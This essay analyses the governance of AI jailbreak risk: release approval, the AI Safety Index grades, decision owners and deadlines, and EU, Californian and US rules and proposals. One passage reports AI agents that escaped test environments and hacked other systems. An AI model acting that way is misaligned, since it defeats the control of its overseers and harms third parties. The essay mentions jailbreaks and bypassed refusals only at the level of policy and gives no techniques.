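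Suppose a company wants to release a stronger model. The chief risk officer writes the limits on misuse, and a board committee approves them. A testing group outside the product division attacks the finished system. The chief executive can approve the release only with the risk officer's written agreement. Reviewers watch the alerts in shifts, and the head of safeguards or a deputy can restrict or withdraw the product. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check everyone else's work.

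A company of 30 people can't give each of these posts to a different person, so one person might write the limits and run the tests. But whoever is responsible for the launch date should not also decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and nobody should audit their own work.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed an agreement with a similar structure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named using Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company should run controls that monitor its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor assesses them. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. As Mascellino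 describes them, none of these layers determines who can stop a release.

### Why the launch team should not judge alone

The engineers who built a safeguard know it best, so they should help test it and present the evidence. But they tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when building it, and the launch matters to their careers. Suppose that five days before the launch, testers find a jailbreak that could be minor or serious. A product manager who calls it serious has to explain a delay to customers and the chief executive, so even an honest manager may prefer to call it minor and keep the date. Anthropic was under similar pressure when it assessed Amazon's finding in June.

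Auditors can also find failures that no one on the launch team has a reason to look for. Users don't complain about a missing classifier, because they notice a filter only when it blocks something. An auditor who asked for logs from every route into the model could have found the 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers much sooner.

Separating the jobs has drawbacks. Reviewers from outside the team know the system less well and slow releases down. Reviewers who are blamed for disasters but never for delays will block too much, so they should also answer for false positives. Review can also become a formality, as it did at NASA before the Challenger launch. This is less likely if reviewers can run their own tests and the company records their objections even when it overrules them.

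### How three safety frameworks assign the decision

OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* describes its own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. A Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. If it isn't, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards.

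Senior leaders can overrule the advisory group, however. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to overrule the group.

OpenAI is more specific about how it changes the rules. Its legal department runs the process, and material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. The company publishes each material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly, although the committee and the subsidiary's board receive the changes "for oversight", which may not include a vote.

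Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives less detail about people and more about jailbreaks. It lists jailbreak detection and patching among the possible safeguards and treats resistance to jailbreaks as evidence about remaining risk. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's misuse thresholds, "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable. For the higher thresholds, that function also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

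The framework doesn't identify this function, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision belongs to safety staff, product executives or both. Google says that it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, which may be true. The Future of Life Institute also finds it unclear which body at Google could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. When deciding what to accept, Google's reviewers may also consider whether a similar model from another company has weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add less risk.

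Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to third-party audits, but criticises it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development and for stating its thresholds in words instead of numbers.

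Under OpenAI's arrangements and the 2025 version of Anthropic's, top executives make the final decision. This is defensible because they are responsible for the whole company, but they are also responsible for its revenue. A stronger rule would require both the chief executive and the risk officer to approve a release, and would refer any disagreement to the board. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Google's sets a deadline in hours for containing a jailbreak or names the person who can withdraw a model at night.

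### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies. The table shows each company's overall grade and score, on a scale where an A is 4.0, and its results in the two domains most relevant to decision-making.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C |
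| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and test results, and surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded domains within their expertise against absolute standards, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

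The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. The evidence also stops on 3 June, six days before Fable 5 came out, so the grades don't reflect how anyone handled that episode. Companies earn credit on two indicators for cooperating with the institute itself, by answering its survey and by endorsing the 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. Both indicators belong to a separate domain on information sharing, so they don't affect the two domain grades in the table.

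These limits make the difference between a C+ and a C fairly unimportant. The gap between a B and an F for governance is more informative, though it may partly reflect how much companies disclose. The indicators include bug bounties and past incidents, but none specifically measures how quickly a company contains a jailbreak. The index is therefore better evidence of what companies have promised than of how they would respond to one.

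The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A limit gives little protection if the company that set it can withdraw it under pressure, which is one reason to want outside enforcement.

### Decisions, owners, evidence and deadlines

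The following arrangement would suit the developer of a closed model. The time limits are examples, except for California's reporting deadlines, and a smaller company would combine some of the roles.

| Decision | Owner | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set or loosen a misuse limit | Chief risk officer, with approval from a board committee | Threat model; the old limit and the reason for changing it | Before testing starts; review every 12 months |
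| Judge the safeguards | Head of testing, outside the product division | Adaptive attacks on the whole product; false positives; the judges' error rate | Report at least 10 working days before release; new tests after any major change |
| Approve a release | Chief executive and chief risk officer together; the board committee if they disagree | Test report; list of unfixed jailbreaks; written case for accepting the remaining risk | At least 5 working days after the test report |
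| Respond to an alert | Reviewer on duty | Flagged messages and the account's recent activity | 1 hour for weapons or an attack in progress; otherwise 1 working day |
| Restrict or withdraw a product | Head of safeguards or deputy | Attempts to reproduce the attack; the tasks it unlocks | Start work within 4 hours; decide within 24 |
| Leave a known jailbreak unfixed | Head of safeguards | Failed attempts to use it on prohibited requests | Approval lapses after 90 days |
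| Notify the authorities | General counsel | Incident record | As the law requires; in California, 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Confirm that safeguards are running | Internal audit | Logs from every route into the model | Automatic check every day; audit every quarter |
| Audit the whole arrangement | Outside auditor chosen by the board committee | All the records above; interviews with staff | Every year; the company answers findings within 30 days |

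If the owner of a decision misses the deadline, the decision should pass automatically to the next person up, and ultimately to the board committee. Otherwise the owner can let a difficult decision lapse without anyone noticing.

### Building on someone else's model

Most businesses that use foundation models don't train them. An online pharmacy, for example, might build a customer assistant on another company's model through an API. The model's developer controls the model and its classifiers, while the pharmacy controls the assistant's instructions, the tools connected to it and the customer accounts. If a customer jailbreaks the assistant to get help making a poison, each company has only part of the information and part of the power to respond.

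The pharmacy should find out which safeguards apply to the API, since they may differ from those in the developer's own app. It should then test the finished assistant, because the pharmacy's own instructions and documents can change how the model behaves. It should also restrict the assistant's tools. An assistant that can look up an order but can't alter a prescription does less harm when someone gets past its refusals.

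If the developer supports it, the pharmacy can attach a coded user number to each request so that the developer can block one abusive customer without cutting off the whole business. The contract should specify who handles reports, how quickly the pharmacy must forward a serious one, and how much notice the pharmacy gets when the developer changes the safeguards. The pharmacy also needs a backup model it has already tested, because Fable 5's users lost the service within hours of the government's order.

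The main European and Californian rules on advanced models apply to developers, so they place few duties on the pharmacy. In Europe, this can change if the pharmacy modifies the model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a business generally becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, but even a little can remove a model's refusals, so a business that fine-tunes should repeat the misuse tests whether or not the law requires it.

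### What is binding and what is voluntary

Even a company with excellent internal controls mostly weighs its own losses. Suppose that delaying a launch costs the company $20 million and nobody else anything. If the safeguards failed, the company would lose $100 million and other people $900 million. The chance of failure below which a launch is worthwhile is:

For the company alone: 20 / 100 = 20%

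For everyone: 20 / (100 + 900) = 2%

When the risk is between 2 and 20 per cent, the company gains by launching and society loses. Governments can narrow this gap by requiring safeguards or by making companies pay for the harm to others.

| Arrangement | Status | Anything specific about jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, but sets no success rate or repair time |
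| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Names jailbreaking as something safeguards must withstand, but sets no pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | No; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| US executive order of 2 June and August testing framework | Voluntary | No known requirement; the tests measure hacking ability |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No; general promises about controls and audits |
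| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiries | Legally enforceable demands for information | No; general consumer protection law |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Voluntary cooperation | Both test for jailbreaks, but neither can order a repair |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but the Code leaves them to argue about what counts as robust enough.

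The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. These investigations concern AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so they may not clarify how much resistance to jailbreaks the law requires.

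California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone gets hurt isn't such an incident by itself. The law makes a company's commitments enforceable, but it puts few limits on how the company handles jailbreaks if its framework says little about them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California applies the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

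The US government's June order is titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). It set up voluntary national security assessments and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The White House finished the testing framework by August. The tests assess what models can do in a cyberattack, and developers choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Such a test can show that a model needs strong safeguards, but it can't show whether the model's safeguards work.

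The word "voluntary" can also be misleading. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A company may therefore need government approval in practice, with no published standard for getting it.

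Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company must form an internal monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing that date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026), so the companies will choose their auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against.

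An auditor also needs to look beyond the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers a company's safety and security practices, which for jailbreaks would include how long the company took to answer past reports. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Records of deadlines and decisions are easier to audit with existing methods than the safety of a new model. But a company can keep perfect records and still have weak safeguards, so the auditor needs evidence from both the records and tests of the model.

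The **FTC**, a consumer protection agency, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it might challenge a company that advertised strong protection against jailbreaks while its own tests showed the opposite. This power gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but not necessarily to improve them.

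Two government testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have found jailbreaks that companies missed, but they depend on developers for early access and cannot force them to fix the problems. CAISI's opinion mattered more than usual in June because another part of the government was already keeping Fable 5 off the market. A law could give either institute a right of access and require developers to respond to its findings by a fixed date.

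### The proposals of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require several of these arrangements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a complete pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

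Outside testing and embedded evaluators are the parts most relevant to jailbreaks. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that they should have access like employees'. Someone with that access could see which jailbreak reports remain open and whether managers overruled the safeguards team, while an ordinary tester sees only the product. The speed limits address a different danger, but slower releases would also leave more time for repairs.

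*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short policy paper with no named author or issuing organisation, would give the federal government more of the work. The proposal is modelled on how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Within six months, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards match the risk.

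A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own limits. But experts have not yet agreed how to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are good enough, so six months seems optimistic for anything beyond a first version. The paper's penalties are also narrower than the rest of it, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks in that work could be liable for the harm, but those penalties would not apply to a company that hid a dangerous jailbreak in a consumer chatbot.

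Members of Congress are considering similar ideas. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). In November, a Republican and two Democrats outlined the SAFE AI Act, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

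Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE bill with two others, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies, while the other two would rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model is released. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force, by which time developers will probably have replaced today's models several times.

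As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills contains a rule specifically about jailbreaks. This is sensible up to a point, because a law that listed today's techniques would soon be out of date. A law could instead require companies to accept reports, contain serious jailbreaks by a deadline and let outsiders test the repair, since those duties would still make sense after the techniques changed.

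### Who can afford the rules

Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", accusing a leading company of wanting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. From a different political direction, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI has its own federal proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

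The concern about costs is reasonable. If audits, records and on-call staff cost $5 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 10 per cent for one earning $50 million. A rule that slows every leading developer equally may also preserve the leader's advantage.

Lawmakers can reduce the first problem by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models. A start-up that builds a scheduling app on another company's model does not need embedded examiners. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects small companies, but a small developer could still train a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that developer, and public funding for the testing would keep the cost manageable. Standard documents also help. METR (2025) published a free example of a safety framework,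 based mainly on the EU Code, but warns that it may not fully comply with the law or reduce risks to acceptable levels.

A company's motives for proposing a rule are a reason to examine the details, especially who writes the standards and who grants exemptions, but they don't show that the rule is bad. Leaving each company to regulate itself also favours large firms, because they can attract customers with safety promises that outsiders can't check.

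### Refusals plus criminal law

Another objection is that special rules are unnecessary. Hacking a hospital and building a bomb are already crimes, and models refuse most people who ask for help with either. On this view, governments should punish the person who misuses a model and leave its developer alone, as they usually do with makers of kitchen knives.

This works reasonably well for much ordinary misuse. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter causes limited harm, lives within reach of the police and has something to lose. Extra rules for developers might prevent little of this misuse and could lead them to block many honest requests.

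Combining refusals with criminal law works much worse against severe threats, because both can be weak against the same attackers. Criminal law mainly acts after the harm, and prison doesn't deter an attacker who expects to die or who works for a foreign state. Boko Haram's commanders and the group Anthropic called GTG-1002 had little reason to fear an American court. GAO's investigators, meanwhile, got past the refusals on every platform they tested.

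Criminal law does little about a developer that knows of a dangerous jailbreak and doesn't fix it. Victims might sue for negligence, but they would need records that the developer may have avoided keeping. A legal duty to log serious reports and decisions would prevent this. The same records would help the police find out who misused a model, which they must do before they can prosecute anyone for it.
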